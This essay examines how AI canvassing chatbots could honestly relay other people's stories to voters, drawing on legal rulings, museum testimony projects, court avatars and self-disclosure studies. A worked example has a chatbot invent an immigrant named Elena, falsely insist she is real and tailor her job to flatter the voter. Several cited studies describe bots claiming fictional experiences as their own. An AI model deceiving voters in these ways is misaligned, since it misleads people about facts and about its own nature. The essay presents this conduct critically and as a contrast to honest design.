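The law is stricter about fake reviews and testimonials. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 5–0 for a rule against them. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the rule covers testimonials attributed to people who don't exist, such as AI-generated fake reviews, and testimonials from real people who never had the experience they describe. Businesses may not create or sell such testimonials, or buy or spread them if they knew or should have known they were fake. The FTC can seek civil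 penalties against those who break the rule knowingly.

That standard would suit AI canvassing well. It treats the invented speaker and the invented experience as separate wrongs, and it leaves a company little room to claim it didn't know what its chatbot makes up. But the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since 21 October 2024, rests on the agency's authority over practices "in or affecting commerce". It defines a "business" as someone who sells products or services (CustomsMobile, *§ 465.1*).

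A company that invents a satisfied customer for its mattresses therefore breaks the rule. The rule almost certainly doesn't cover a campaign that invents a grateful immigrant to win votes for cheaper tuition, because the campaign isn't selling anything. American courts also protect political speech more strongly than advertising, so Congress could not extend the rule to campaigns without a constitutional fight. For now, the campaign that runs a canvassing chatbot in the United States and the company that built its model mostly decide whether it tells voters about people who don't exist.

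## What would it take for an AI to pass on someone else's story honestly?

A canvasser can retell a friend's experience honestly without much thought. She knows that the friend exists, what the friend would mind her repeating, and roughly how unusual the story is. A chatbot knows none of this unless the people who run it supply the information. They need to make sure of five things:

1. The person exists, and someone can trace the account back to them.
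2. The listener knows whose story it is and that the AI never met the person.
3. The person agreed to this use of the story.
4. Nobody has changed the details to suit the listener.
5. The listener does not take a rare experience for a common one.

### Does the person exist?

Even professionals can mistake a language model's inventions for fact. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief containing court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes.

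The other side could expose those inventions because courts publish their decisions, and the fake ones weren't among them. Nobody keeps a register of life stories, so a voter who hears about a roofer in Memphis who missed his mother's funeral in Honduras can't look him up, and asking the chatbot doesn't help them check.

The remedy is to stop the model from supplying stories from memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documented accounts and gives the model the closest match. The model can still misquote the account, because it generates the words itself. In a stricter design, the model only picks an account by its number, and ordinary software inserts the stored words.

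Museums have used something close to the stricter design for years. In Dimensions in Testimony, the USC Shoah Foundation lets visitors put questions to video recordings of Holocaust survivors and other witnesses to history. An interviewer asks each survivor about 1,000 questions, and the team stores every answer as a separate clip. When a visitor asks a question, the software turns it into search terms and plays the recorded answer that fits best, without composing any words of its own. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, describes the recordings as non-generative and counts more than a dozen museums that use them.

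The software can still play the wrong answer. If a visitor asks whether a survivor forgave the camp guards and it plays her answer about forgiving her brother, the visitor learns something false even though every word is hers. The foundation therefore logs every question, and its staff review the logs and link questions to better answers by hand. A canvassing chatbot would need similar supervision, and it would also need to tell people when the collection has no answer.

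A story told by an invented person isn't real, even if software built that person from material it retrieved. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two talking avatars that a team at the United Nations University made. Amina simulates a refugee from Sudan in the Metche camp in Chad, and Abdalla simulates a fighter in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese armed group. AI programs gathered research and cultural material about people in these situations, and the avatars draw on it when they answer.

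The team tested Amina with 20 survey questions that were not in this material, and its answers matched those of real refugees on 16. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even a perfect score would only show that Amina answers as refugees generally do. When the reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* asked how it had come to the camp, the avatar said it had fled the city of Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep its children safe. Many people did flee Al Junaynah, but Amina and its children are fictional.

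Humanitarian workers and mediators criticized the avatars at a workshop. One asked why anyone would present refugees "as AI creations" when millions of them could tell their own stories. Others worried that the avatars would reinforce biases or play down real suffering.

In his reply, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) agrees that avatars should not replace contact with refugees. He thinks they could prepare staff for that contact, or help when a disease outbreak makes surveys impossible. He also thinks aid organizations will lose the chance to shape the technology if they leave it to companies. His working paper recommends that refugee-led organizations from Darfur review and approve Amina.

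This defence works better for Abdalla than for Amina. A mediator who rehearses a negotiation with an avatar knows that it is an exercise and doesn't need the fighter to exist. Refugees could correct errors and stereotypes in Amina and approve the result, but the escape it describes would still not have happened to anyone. Amina could be used honestly in a conversation with a voter only if it were openly presented as an invented character.

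### Whose words are they?

Listeners can know that a machine is talking and still be wrong about who wrote the words, as happened in an Arizona courtroom. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. For the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a statement on her brother's behalf, and an AI avatar with his face and voice delivered it. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the avatar told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and said it believed in forgiveness.

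The avatar opened by disclosing that it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", as KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that the judge praised the video and called the forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years, although the prosecution had asked for nine.

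In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals left the conviction in place but ordered a new sentencing. The judges wrote that the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". In their view, the video erased the distinction between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and what he might actually have said. According to Centrum.cz's *Sestra nechala AI mluvit hlasem mrtvého bratra u soudu*, the judges could not determine how much the video had added to the sentence, but had no doubt that it contributed.

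The other side has a reasonable case. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family had argued that the video clearly credited the sister and was no different from other videos courts see at sentencing. The trial judge seems to have understood this, since he told the family they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it". Prosecutors have appealed to the state Supreme Court, which may overturn the ruling. The ruling also concerns fairness to a man facing prison, which calls for stricter rules than a chat with a voter.

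The judge's reaction still matters for canvassing because a voter with less training and less at stake is unlikely to be more careful than he was. He had been told that the avatar was an AI and apparently knew that the sister was behind it, but he took its forgiveness as evidence of the dead man's character.

The family could easily have attributed the message better. Fakti.bg's *Arizona Court Overturns Conviction Over AI Video of Victim* reports that Wales will present the message in her own name at the new hearing, so the court will hear what a sister believes about her brother. The family also had an interview that Pelkey recorded months before his death, and used its audio to make the artificial voice. They could have played a passage from it so that the judge heard Pelkey's own words.

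To attribute a story, a chatbot should tell the listener who lived through the events, who wrote them down and when. It should put the person's words in quotation marks or tell the story in the third person, because an unquoted "I" could be mistaken for the chatbot. It must also avoid phrases such as "a woman told me", which suggest a meeting that never took place.

### Who gave permission?

The hardest cases for consent involve the dead. On 14 February 2024, six years after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, two gun-control groups launched the Shotline. The website let people send members of Congress voice messages in AI-generated versions of gun-violence victims' voices. By that September, people had used it to make more than 160,000 calls (KERA News, *More than 160,000 calls made to Congress using the AI-generated voices*, 2024).

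The victims' families gave their permission, according to MM+M. One voice is that of Joaquin Oliver, who died at Parkland aged 17. Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024) quotes a line from his message, "my parents used AI to recreate my voice", which tells listeners who is really calling. Another message uses the voice of Uziyah Garcia, who was ten when a gunman killed him at his school in Uvalde, Texas. It describes the attack in the first person and adds that nothing has changed since.

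The attack is on the public record, but a fourth-grader killed in it could not have complained about what politicians did after his death. His family is surely the right party to ask for permission, and relatives can speak with great authority about losing a child, but their permission doesn't make their opinions his.

Joaquin Oliver's parents later created an avatar of him that answered questions live, and Jim Acosta, a former CNN journalist, interviewed it in August 2025. According to Semafor, they made it from things Joaquin had written, said and posted online, and it called for "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement". The Daily Beast's *Jim Acosta Defends AI Interview With Parkland Shooting Victim* reports that the material included fictional stories he wrote, so the avatar might present a character's view as Joaquin's own.

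One critic told Acosta that he was interviewing ChatGPT and not Joaquin Oliver. Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, said he had no illusion of bringing his son back, and that anyone who had a problem with the AI had "the wrong problem", because the real one was that somebody had shot his son. That is a strong answer to people who find the avatar distasteful, but it doesn't settle whether the views are Joaquin's. This will matter more if the avatar joins onstage debates, as Manuel Oliver plans, because it will have to take positions on matters nobody ever raised with Joaquin.

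Living people can set the terms for how their stories are used. Holocaust survivors served on the committee that first advised on Dimensions in Testimony. The people being recorded could stop the camera whenever they liked, and the USC Shoah Foundation promised them and their families not to edit, alter or censor any answer. The foundation also makes formal agreements with museums about how they present the recordings. So the survivors agreed to let strangers question recordings of them, as happens now.

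An undocumented immigrant who tells her story to a local newspaper hasn't agreed to let a campaign use it. Anyone may quote the article and name the paper, and people don't usually ask permission. But a campaign's chatbot could repeat her story to 50,000 voters, some of them hostile, with enough detail to identify her. So the campaign should ask her first, even where the law doesn't require it. It should tell her which side it is on and which details it will use, and let her withdraw later.

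People may later withdraw their stories, which is another reason to keep them in a separate collection. Staff can delete a record in a minute, but it is far harder to remove one person's story from a model trained on it, or to be sure that the removal worked.

### Should the story fit the listener?

Language models are good at adapting a text to its reader, which is dangerous when the text is a true story. Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Perfectly to a Tee*. They asked 346 people aged 18 to 25 to pick a negative thought they often had, such as that they were falling behind others, and to describe their situation. They randomly assigned about half to read a story based on a real person's experience of a similar difficulty. The others read a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to match the situation they had described.

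The published examples show how much the rewriting could change. In one, the original narrator is too hard on themselves and learns to repeat a few kind phrases. The reader is a lonely, introverted student who moved abroad for university and missed the Dean's List. In GPT-4's version, the narrator is introverted, lonely, far from home and under pressure to make the Dean's List. None of that is in the original story. Yet the researchers had told the model to introduce its text as "someone's experience that might resonate with you".

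The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 for the paid online workers and the students who took part. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

| Rating | Group | Original story | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatability | Online workers | 5.16 | 5.75 |
| Relatability | Students | 4.48 | 5.05 |
| Authenticity | Online workers | 5.03 | 4.92* |
| Authenticity | Students | 4.34 | 4.29* |

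The rewritten stories also helped more. Among the online workers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points after GPT-4's version and by 0.26 after the original. The difference among students was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

Readers did not find the altered stories noticeably less authentic, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers asked how authentically the stories portrayed characters, settings and emotions, not whether the events had happened. Some readers grew suspicious when a story matched their own situation too exactly. But some readers of the original stories also thought an AI had written them, so suspicion was not a reliable sign that a story had been altered.

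A campaign therefore can't count on listeners to notice when a chatbot has altered a story, and it has a motive to allow the changes. In the mental-health exercise, the useful part of a story was the coping strategy, which the researchers told GPT-4 not to change. In an argument about immigration, the details are evidence, so if the chatbot changes an immigrant's job to nursing because the voter is a nurse, the voter learns something false about who immigrants are.

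A chatbot can harmlessly shorten or translate an account if it keeps the meaning, and it can change a name to protect the teller if it tells the listener it has done so.

### A true story can still mislead

A chatbot that never changes a story can still search for the one that suits each listener best. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 accounts of immigrants in one state. Five are about immigrants who served in the US military, and another five are about immigrants who committed a violent crime. A campaign for legal status tells each of 10,000 voters about one of the soldiers, and a campaign for deportations tells each of another 10,000 about one of the criminals.

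All 20,000 voters have heard a real story that a fact-checker would find accurate. If the voters in each group come to believe that one immigrant in ten is like the person they heard about, their estimate is 20 times the true share in the collection, which is one in 200. The two groups also disagree with each other more than before.

Not all such selection is dishonest. Advocates have always chosen their best examples, and people can allow for that if they know they are hearing from a campaign. A chatbot therefore has to say which side it works for. Even then, people probably won't allow enough for software, because a canvasser chooses among the few stories she knows, while a chatbot can search thousands and pick a different one for every voter.

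The campaign can limit the damage by setting a rule for choosing stories before the conversation begins, such as picking at random among all the accounts that deal with the voter's concern. When a story is unusual in a way that matters to the policy, the chatbot should say so unprompted. If a campaign against immigration relays a bereaved father's account of a violent crime, it should also tell voters the crime rate, and its opponents should likewise tell voters how many immigrants serve.

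A rule for choosing stories can't correct a lopsided collection. People who volunteer for an interview differ from those who stay silent, and undocumented immigrants with the most to fear may be the least likely to speak. Holocaust survivors' testimonies are an extreme case, because the people the Nazis murdered could not record any. Museum visitors who heard only survivors might think that most of Europe's threatened Jews escaped, so museums show the recordings alongside the wider history.

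### What form should the story take?

The campaign can relay experience in several ways. Some leave out most of the story to stay accurate, and others keep a story but make weaker claims about it.

| Form | What the listener gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a published account and naming its source | The person's own words, which anyone can look up | The person may not expect a campaign to use them |
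| Playing a recording | The person's voice, and perhaps their face | The software may pick a clip that answers a different question |
| Summarizing several accounts with numbers | A sense of how experiences vary | Little of any one story remains, and the numbers may not fit the wider population |
| Telling a labelled composite | One connected story made of real events | Such a combination may hardly ever occur in one life |
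| Telling a labelled invented story | A clear picture of how a rule works | It is no evidence that anything happened, and the listener may forget the label |
| Introducing a willing person | Answers to the listener's own questions | It takes that person's time and may expose them to abuse |

Playing a recording has the best experimental support, because canvassers changed attitudes by playing a stranger's story on a phone. It also gives the model the fewest chances to make mistakes. A quotation with its source is the nearest equivalent in text. An invented story, labelled as invented, is most useful for explaining something, such as what a student without legal status would pay at a state university.

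Introducing a real person best answers the workshop's complaint that refugees can speak for themselves. The USC Shoah Foundation itself writes that nothing can replace the interaction between two human beings. But if a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations and 2% of voters ask to speak with someone, volunteers would have to take 200 calls. At half an hour each, they would spend 100 hours on the phone, some of it with people who want to insult them. A campaign could start by passing on written questions and letting the volunteers decide which to answer.

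### One conversation, told two ways

The conditions are easier to see in a single conversation. The voter, the immigrant and the interviews in this example are all invented.

Carol tells a campaign's chatbot that her grandfather waited years to immigrate legally and that others should wait their turn too. She mentions that her daughter is a nurse. The chatbot answers, "Your grandfather's patience deserves respect. I know a woman named Elena who came here when she was six. She's a nurse too, and she still has no papers. Most people who came as children are stuck like her." Carol asks whether Elena is real. "Yes," it replies, "and talking with her changed how I see this."

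Now suppose the campaign has recorded interviews with 60 immigrants who agreed to let its chatbot use the recordings. The chatbot said at the start that it is an AI and that the campaign supports legal status. Carol makes the same remark, and this time the chatbot answers: "Your grandfather's patience deserves respect. I'm an AI, so I don't know anyone in this position, but I can pass on part of an interview. A woman we call Elena, which isn't her real name, came here at six and now cleans offices. She told our interviewer in March, 'I found out I had no papers when I went for my driver's licence.' She agreed to let us share this. Of the 60 people we interviewed, 14 came here as children. I chose her from those 14 because a child doesn't decide whether to wait. Would you like to hear her say it?"

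Carol asks whether Elena has ever tried to get legal status. The chatbot replies, "She doesn't say in the interview. I can ask the campaign to pass your question on to her, or I can explain what the law allows."

The sentence about the grandfather is the same in both versions because it contains no claim about the AI's past. Instead of saying "I know a woman," the chatbot now cites a dated interview and tells Carol that Elena is not the woman's real name. It quotes Elena from the stored record, and it offers to play the recording instead of assuring Carol that Elena is real. It no longer claims that Elena changed its mind.

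Elena now cleans offices because that is her job in the interview. The first chatbot made her a nurse to please Carol, whose daughter is one. If one of the 14 had been a nurse, the chatbot could have chosen her, but it should then have told Carol why.

No evidence supported the phrase "most people who came as children." The count of 14 out of 60 covers only the people interviewed, so Carol can see that Elena is not the only one, but not how many such people live in the country. The chatbot also explains why it chose Elena. Carol can reject the reason, perhaps by replying that Elena's parents did decide, and the two can argue about that openly.

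A real system would be most likely to make something up when asked about Elena's legal status. A language model can easily produce a plausible answer that fits the rest of her story, such as a lawyer who took her savings. The campaign has to instruct the model to add nothing that isn't in the interview, and its staff have to read the logs to check whether it does.

The honest answer is also longer, at about 100 words, while Chen and colleagues limited their chatbot to 60 words per message. The campaign could split it into two messages, but the first would need to make clear that the speaker is an AI and that Elena's words come from an interview, because Carol may close the window before she reads the second.

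## Will people tell their own story to a machine that has none to give back?

Most people will tell a stranger on the doorstep something about their lives, but Experiment 2 showed that they usually do so only if the canvasser invites them to. The canvassers did this by asking a question and telling a story of their own. An AI can ask the question, but it has no story of its own to tell.

Voters may not need to tell a story to change their minds, since Kalla and Broockman's later studies found no loss of effect when canvassers stopped asking for one. An AI still needs to hear from the voter, though, because it can't pick a relevant account to pass on until it knows what the voter has been through or worries about.

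People tend to reveal something about themselves after the person they are talking to has done so, which psychologists call reciprocity of self-disclosure. A woman who mentions her divorce to a new colleague will probably hear something more personal back than if she had mentioned the weather. The colleague feels some pressure to share something similarly personal. Her story also suggests that personal subjects are welcome and that she is unlikely to sneer, since she has made herself vulnerable first. A machine that tells an intimate story can create that pressure and show that personal subjects are welcome, but it hasn't made itself vulnerable.

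Text chat may strengthen the tendency. *From perception to behavior* proposes that people find a partner's first disclosure more intimate in a text conversation than face to face, and so disclose something more intimate in return. That theory is about two people typing to each other, though.

### When the machine goes first

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that had first revealed something about itself, and that the order of the questions also mattered. For example, the computer might say that it could run much faster than most software required, so much of its power went unused, and then ask about the person's biggest disappointment in life. The wording hints at a frustration that a processor doesn't have, but the computer's disclosures were true, so Moon's experiment is the best evidence that an honest machine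 can prompt people to reciprocate.

People seem to respond this way out of habit. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers and reciprocated what the computers did. They argued that these are overlearned social behaviours, not a sign that people take computers for human. The habit has limits. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they were typing to a person in the next room. Those who believed their partner was a person did much more to build a relationship than those who knew it was a program.

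*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a longer test, which Lee and colleagues first published in 2020. For three weeks, 47 students chatted with a bot for seven to ten minutes a day. The bot asked all of them about their day and, every other day, asked two sensitive questions, such as whether a friend, relative or stranger had ever abused them. One group got only these questions. With the other two groups, the bot also made small talk, disclosing a little about itself to one group and a lot to the other.

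Students whose bot disclosed a lot wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions. They also revealed more of their feelings than the group whose bot disclosed nothing and made no small talk, and the gap widened after about the eleventh day. One of them expressed a sense of reciprocity, saying, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". But students in the group without small talk complained that the chats resembled a daily survey, so they may have revealed less because they were bored. It is fairer to compare the two groups that had small talk, where more disclosure by the bot produced longer answers but no significant difference in how much feeling the students revealed.

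The bot's disclosures were partly honest. It said at the start that its makers had built it on a human counsellor's background and experience, and the students knew they were talking to a program. But it then spoke of thoughts and experiences as its own, which Lee calls "ostensible" self-disclosure. Even if every detail came from the counsellor's life, it was false for the bot to present them as its own.

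Later researchers mostly stopped drawing the bot's stories from real people. *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, by Park, Park and Seo, describes a bot that shares "its own worries" before it asks students about theirs. The worries can't have been its own, since a bot takes no exams. Students named their sources of stress more concretely to this bot than to an otherwise identical one that shared nothing. Their stress scores from these conversations were also more often within a point of their scores on a standard questionnaire, 94% of the time against 86%.

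In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Jung and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o ask people about a career worry, write five fictional characters who had faced the same one, and let each person choose a character to talk to. In an analysis of 170 people, participants rated rapport higher in these conversations than in those with a plain chatbot or one that only said things like "I've felt that too". The characters' lives were entirely invented, although people who had just picked a character from a list had good reason to suspect so. Choosing may itself have raised the ratings, because nobody in the other two groups chose a partner. The researchers measured how people felt about the conversation, not how much they revealed.

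In the most recent experiment, people reported telling a robot less about themselves when it shared fictional experiences, the opposite of what the designers expected. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, gave GPT-4o's voice to an industrial robot arm that sorted pipes while each of 50 participants sorted fittings beside it. For half of them, the software rewrote the robot's replies to include the fictional experiences. Those participants rated their own self-disclosure about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for their backgrounds, and felt less well coordinated with the robot, though they spoke about as many words as the others. A robot arm's claim to a personal past is implausible, and the same may be true of a chatbot that has just said it is an AI.

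None of these experiments compared true disclosures with invented ones from the same machine, so we don't know whether inventing them adds anything. Moon's computer got people to talk about themselves by sharing facts about its own hardware, which suggests that a disclosure needn't be a life story.

### Interviewers that offer nothing

An AI may not have to disclose anything about itself to get people to talk. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,243 US adults on immigration and trade tariffs. Some took an ordinary survey, while others talked with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. On immigration, the chatbot group wrote about 70 more words, more than double the usual amount, and gave 0.75 more reasons for their views. The interviews took a median of 14 minutes, compared with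 6 for the ordinary survey, but satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale.

NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, found something similar in July 2024. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,800 people to a survey with or without a chatbot that followed up on their answers. When the chatbot asked people to say more, their answers became more specific and better explained. The first follow-up led an extra 2 to 3% of respondents to quit, but later ones did not increase that number. Everyone had agreed beforehand that they might talk with an AI.

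In both experiments, participants were asked for opinions and everyday facts, such as their job or favourite news source. Someone can explain at length why she wants a stricter border without mentioning the winter her family lived on a neighbour's charity. Her explanation is more like the arguments in deep canvassing than the personal stories.

Lee's students are better evidence on intimate subjects, because even the bot that disclosed nothing asked them about abuse and death. Several students said they could answer because the listener wasn't human. One, whose bot had disclosed nothing about itself, said that with a person "I would feel embarrassed". Others said they would worry about how even an anonymous stranger online would react, whereas with the bot they could concentrate on how they felt. An AI's lack of a life is an advantage here, because it has no neighbours or relatives who might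 hear the story.

The claim that a listener must tell a story to hear one also seems too strong for conversations between people. According to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), listeners who are warm and don't judge tend to hear more, and people choose much the same topics with a human, a humanoid robot and a voice without a body. So voters will probably still tell an AI their stories, but give shorter answers to the most personal questions. They are most likely to lose the sense that they owe the other party an answer, and without it some will close the chat window.

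### Feeling heard, and what the label takes away

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, compared replies from people with replies from an AI. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The researchers could separate the two effects because they sometimes mislabeled the source of a reply, as Labroots (2024) explains.

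A campaign could not honestly hide that its canvasser is an AI. Disclosing this doesn't make the AI's replies any worse, but people respond less well to replies labeled as coming from an AI. It is uncertain how large this effect is in a conversation of many exchanges, as opposed to one reply. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, found that talking about their emotions did people as much good when they thought the partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the research as conflicting. Some studies find that social gestures from an AI feel empty or inappropriate, and others find that people respond to them meaningfully, even though people generally think an AI can't feel or care.

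The penalty may matter little for persuasion, since attentive listening did not make human canvassers' stories any more persuasive. It matters more for whether people enjoy the conversation and would have another.

People can also feel heard by a listener who has misunderstood them. In the NORC experiment, the chatbot sometimes sorted an answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. When people explained their rating of the economy, they confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, while most independent coders agreed with only 67% of them. Respondents were apparently being agreeable. Deep canvassers often restate what a voter has told them, and if a chatbot does the same, voters will confirm some restatements that are wrong.

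### What can an AI truthfully say about itself?

Before it asks for a story, an honest AI can still explain why it is asking and offer someone else's story as an example. When the script reaches the compassion question, a campaign's chatbot could say, "I'm an AI, so I've never been ill or out of work, and I have no story of my own to trade. The campaign that runs me supports legal status, and it has me ask about a time you needed help because remembering one can change how people see the issue. I don't know whether it will seem relevant to you. If you'd like an example first, I can share what someone told a newspaper about such a time."

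Each part serves a purpose that the canvasser's story serves at the door. When the AI admits that it has no such experience, it makes a disclosure in Moon's sense, a true and slightly awkward fact about the speaker. Giving the reason for the question lets the voter decide whether to go along with it, and admitting doubt makes it easier for the voter to say that the comparison doesn't fit. The newspaper account shows what kind of answer is welcome, and it is subject to the same conditions as any relayed account.

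Some evidence supports that last substitute. In a later study in the same thesis, Lee had a bot share other users' experiences of keeping a journal, and people then disclosed deeper thoughts. But some found the bot less engaging when it showed only peers who had done well. A campaign that relays only uplifting stories might put people off in the same way. Nobody has tested the whole introduction on voters, and it could well lower the number who answer.

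The AI should say plainly that it had no childhood, because "my childhood wasn't quite like yours" implies that it had one. It needs to be more careful when it talks about feelings. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have inner states, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the question as unsettled. "Your story moved me" therefore claims too much, and so does "I'm a program and feel nothing". If a voter asks, the AI can say that nobody knows for certain whether it has feelings and that the voter shouldn't count on it having any.

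Usually the AI can avoid the subject of its inner life by responding to the event. If a voter describes a night in a hospital, the AI can say "That sounds frightening," which is true or false whatever goes on inside the machine. The temptation to say more will be strong, because hinting at an inner life is an ideal way to reciprocate. A chatbot that says it sometimes wonders whether it is lonely would invite a lonely voter to confide in it, and no fact-checker could prove the remark false.

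### Asking to learn and asking to steer

Suppose the chatbot asks a voter named Ray about his experience with immigrants, and he says that one was his landlord and kept his deposit. A chatbot that asks only to steer him treats this as an obstacle, so it says that must have been hard and moves on to the compassion question. If it asks to learn, it finds out what happened, grants that Ray was cheated, and takes that into account in the rest of the conversation. It might say that his experience is a fair reason to want tenants better protected, and ask whether he thinks it bears on legal status.

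A machine's interest in Ray is as uncertain as its other inner states, but one can check whether his answer can change what the chatbot says next, or only which technique it tries, and whether anyone at the campaign will read voters' objections. If every answer leads to the same request at the end, the question was only a means of persuading him.

Human canvassers also ask questions in order to persuade. The teams behind the immigration scripts chose the compassion question for the effect they thought it had on voters. But a canvasser who hears about Ray's deposit may come to see the issue differently, and may tell the other canvassers about it over dinner. A chatbot carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone builds it to.

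Even a sincere question can change people's views. In the Ohio State experiment, people who had explained their views to the chatbot were slightly more polarized afterwards, by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. A deep canvasser wants the opposite. Asking for reasons may lead people to build a case for what they already think, which would be an argument for asking about experiences instead. In Moon's second experiment, exchanging intimate information with a computer affected how people behaved toward it later, and she drew out the implications for marketing. A company or campaign therefore has a motive to get people to confide in a machine even if it doesn't care what they say.

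### Who else hears the story?

A canvasser leaves the doorstep with a rating, a few notes and a memory of the conversation that will fade. A chatbot normally leaves a word-for-word transcript, which its operator can keep, search and link to a name on the voter roll. If 10,000 voters talk with it and 77% tell a personal story, as in the full conversation of Experiment 1, the campaign will hold 7,700 people's stories, some of which will mention an illness, a violent husband or a conviction.

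The voter may also reveal someone else's secret, such as that a brother-in-law has no immigration papers. If one in twenty of the 7,700 transcripts mentions such a person, that makes 385 people whom the immigration authorities might want to find. None of them agreed to the conversation. A court order, a careless employee or a hacker could expose the transcripts.

People don't seem to guard against others reading what they tell a chatbot. Several students in Lee's study said they felt comfortable disclosing even though they knew researchers might read their answers. One acknowledged that a research team was running the chatbot, "but I'm facing only the chatbot". When Lee later had the bot introduce a mental health professional and pass on what students had told it, they went on disclosing to the bot as deeply as before. That trust is useful with a therapist, but we can't infer much about how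 safe people are with a campaign from how comfortable they feel talking to its chatbot.

Telling people that the chatbot won't remember them could lead them to confide in it under a false impression of privacy. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a bot that presented itself as a companion who remembered past chats with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. When the first conversation was about emotions, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger, which seemed more anonymous and less judgmental. A canvassing chatbot talks to most voters only once, so the role of stranger suits it. But if the operator stores the transcript, "I won't remember this" is true only of the model, and a voter will hear it as a promise about the operator too.

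The campaign can make the promise true by deleting the transcript when the conversation ends and keeping only the two ratings. But its staff need transcripts to check whether the chatbot invents details, so a reasonable compromise is to keep them for a short, stated period, with names removed and no copy for the company that supplies the model. Before asking for a story, the chatbot should explain this and say that the voter needn't name anyone or reveal whether a friend has papers.

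Deletion also removes a tempting source of stories. The robot arm's fictional experiences were summaries of earlier conversations, and a real chatbot does have earlier conversations. "A man I talked with last week lost his deposit to his landlord" would be one of the few true stories an AI could tell from its own history. But Ray told it that story in confidence, and his landlord may live down the street from the next voter.

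## How much persuasive effect does an honest AI give up?

An honest canvassing chatbot lacks up to three things that may help a human canvasser persuade. It can't tell a story as its own, it may have to admit that a machine wrote the words, and nobody will take it for a person. A campaign can avoid some of these losses. For example, if the chatbot quotes a recorded interview with an immigrant, the words are a human's, though the chatbot still can't claim to have lived the story.

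The best way to measure the total loss would be to compare a chatbot that invents stories with an otherwise identical one that relays real ones. No published experiment seems to have done this, so any estimate has to combine experiments that each tested part of the question.

### Why 0.12 for an AI isn't better than 0.08 for a canvasser

The AI that held deep-canvassing conversations about immigration had effects of d = 0.12 on prejudice and 0.14 on policy, while human canvassers had an effect of 0.08. These figures come from very different situations, but if they were comparable, an honest AI could lose a third of its effect and still do as well as a person.

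The AI's participants had agreed to take an online survey, whereas Kalla and Broockman studied canvassers who knocked on doors unannounced. Their effect of 0.08 includes the voters who broke off the conversation. Among voters who took part, the effect in Experiment 1 was 0.12, which matches the AI's effect on prejudice.

The comparison also favours the AI because researchers measured its effect right after the conversation, while the canvassers' 0.08 averages surveys taken from about a week to several months later. Kalla and Broockman note that, for most of the few strategies known to reduce prejudice, the effects fade within days. The tuition chatbots kept 57% of their effect after five weeks. If the immigration AI's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.12–0.14 to 0.07–0.08 over that time.

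There is no good way to correct for the difference between survey participants and voters at the door. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage with the chatbot, than people recruited through Meta advertisements. The experts they consulted disagreed widely about how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey carries over to the real world, with guesses as high as 60%. The share for a chat may be higher or lower.

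The field trials also had a selected sample, since canvassers visited only the few people who had answered a survey invitation. Still, most of the differences make the AI look better. The persuasive effect lost to honesty is easier to estimate within a single experiment, where researchers change only one thing.

### What does "I" add to a story?

Researchers at Northeastern University tested first-person stories with a virtual exercise counsellor, an animated character that talked with older adults every day to encourage them to walk. They randomly assigned 26 people, aged 54 to 67, to two equal groups. One group heard the counsellor tell stories as if they were from her own life. The other heard the same stories, with little more than the pronouns changed, about a friend of hers who was also an exercise counsellor. People took part for 29 days on average.

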